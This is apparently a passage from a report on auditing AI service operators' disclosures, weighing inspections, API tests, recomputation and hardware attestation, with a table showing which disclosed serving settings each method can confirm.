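An inspector with administrator access could hash the weight files, read each engine's start-up options and watch the step log for a few hours. This would be enough to check most of the fixed entries on the sheet without relying on subtle traces in the answers, and it would work for closed models and any type of processor.

An inspection's findings apply only to the servers and hours the inspector saw. An operator with a week's notice could switch to the disclosed settings for the visit and switch back afterwards. Choosing servers at random, arriving unannounced and comparing that day's records with earlier ones would make this harder. Unlike the API tests and recomputation, inspection of serving stacks has no published error rate, so its value depends heavily on the inspector's skill and access.

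### What each method can confirm

Even with all these checks, an operator could route a very small share of requests elsewhere, keep servers hidden from the auditor, or tamper with protected hardware. The risk of being caught rises with the amount of cheating, so large and lasting deceptions are much harder to hide than rare ones.

In the table, "partly" means a method can expose some false statements or confirm the entry only for some servers, times or models. The recomputation column assumes that the verifier has the weights, seeds and logs that the operator committed to in advance. The attestation column assumes that the hardware is intact and that the measurements include all the software and settings. The inspection column applies only to the day of the visit. Signed logs have no column because, with logs alone, an outsider would still have to take every entry on trust.

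| Disclosed field | Public API tests | Recomputation | Attestation | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Partly | Confirmable | Confirmable | Confirmable |
| Engine and version | On trust | Partly | Confirmable | Confirmable |
| Hardware class | On trust | Partly | Confirmable | Confirmable |
| Format of the weights | Partly | Confirmable | Confirmable | Confirmable |
| Format of the KV cache | On trust | Confirmable | Confirmable | Confirmable |
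| Kernel mode | Partly | Confirmable | Confirmable | Confirmable |
| Sampling defaults | Partly | Confirmable | Confirmable | Confirmable |
| System prompt | Partly | Confirmable | Partly | Confirmable |
| Distribution of batch sizes | On trust | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Share of prompt tokens from cache | On trust | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Routing shares | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
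| Dated change log | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Conditions of a past safety test | On trust | Partly | Partly | On trust |
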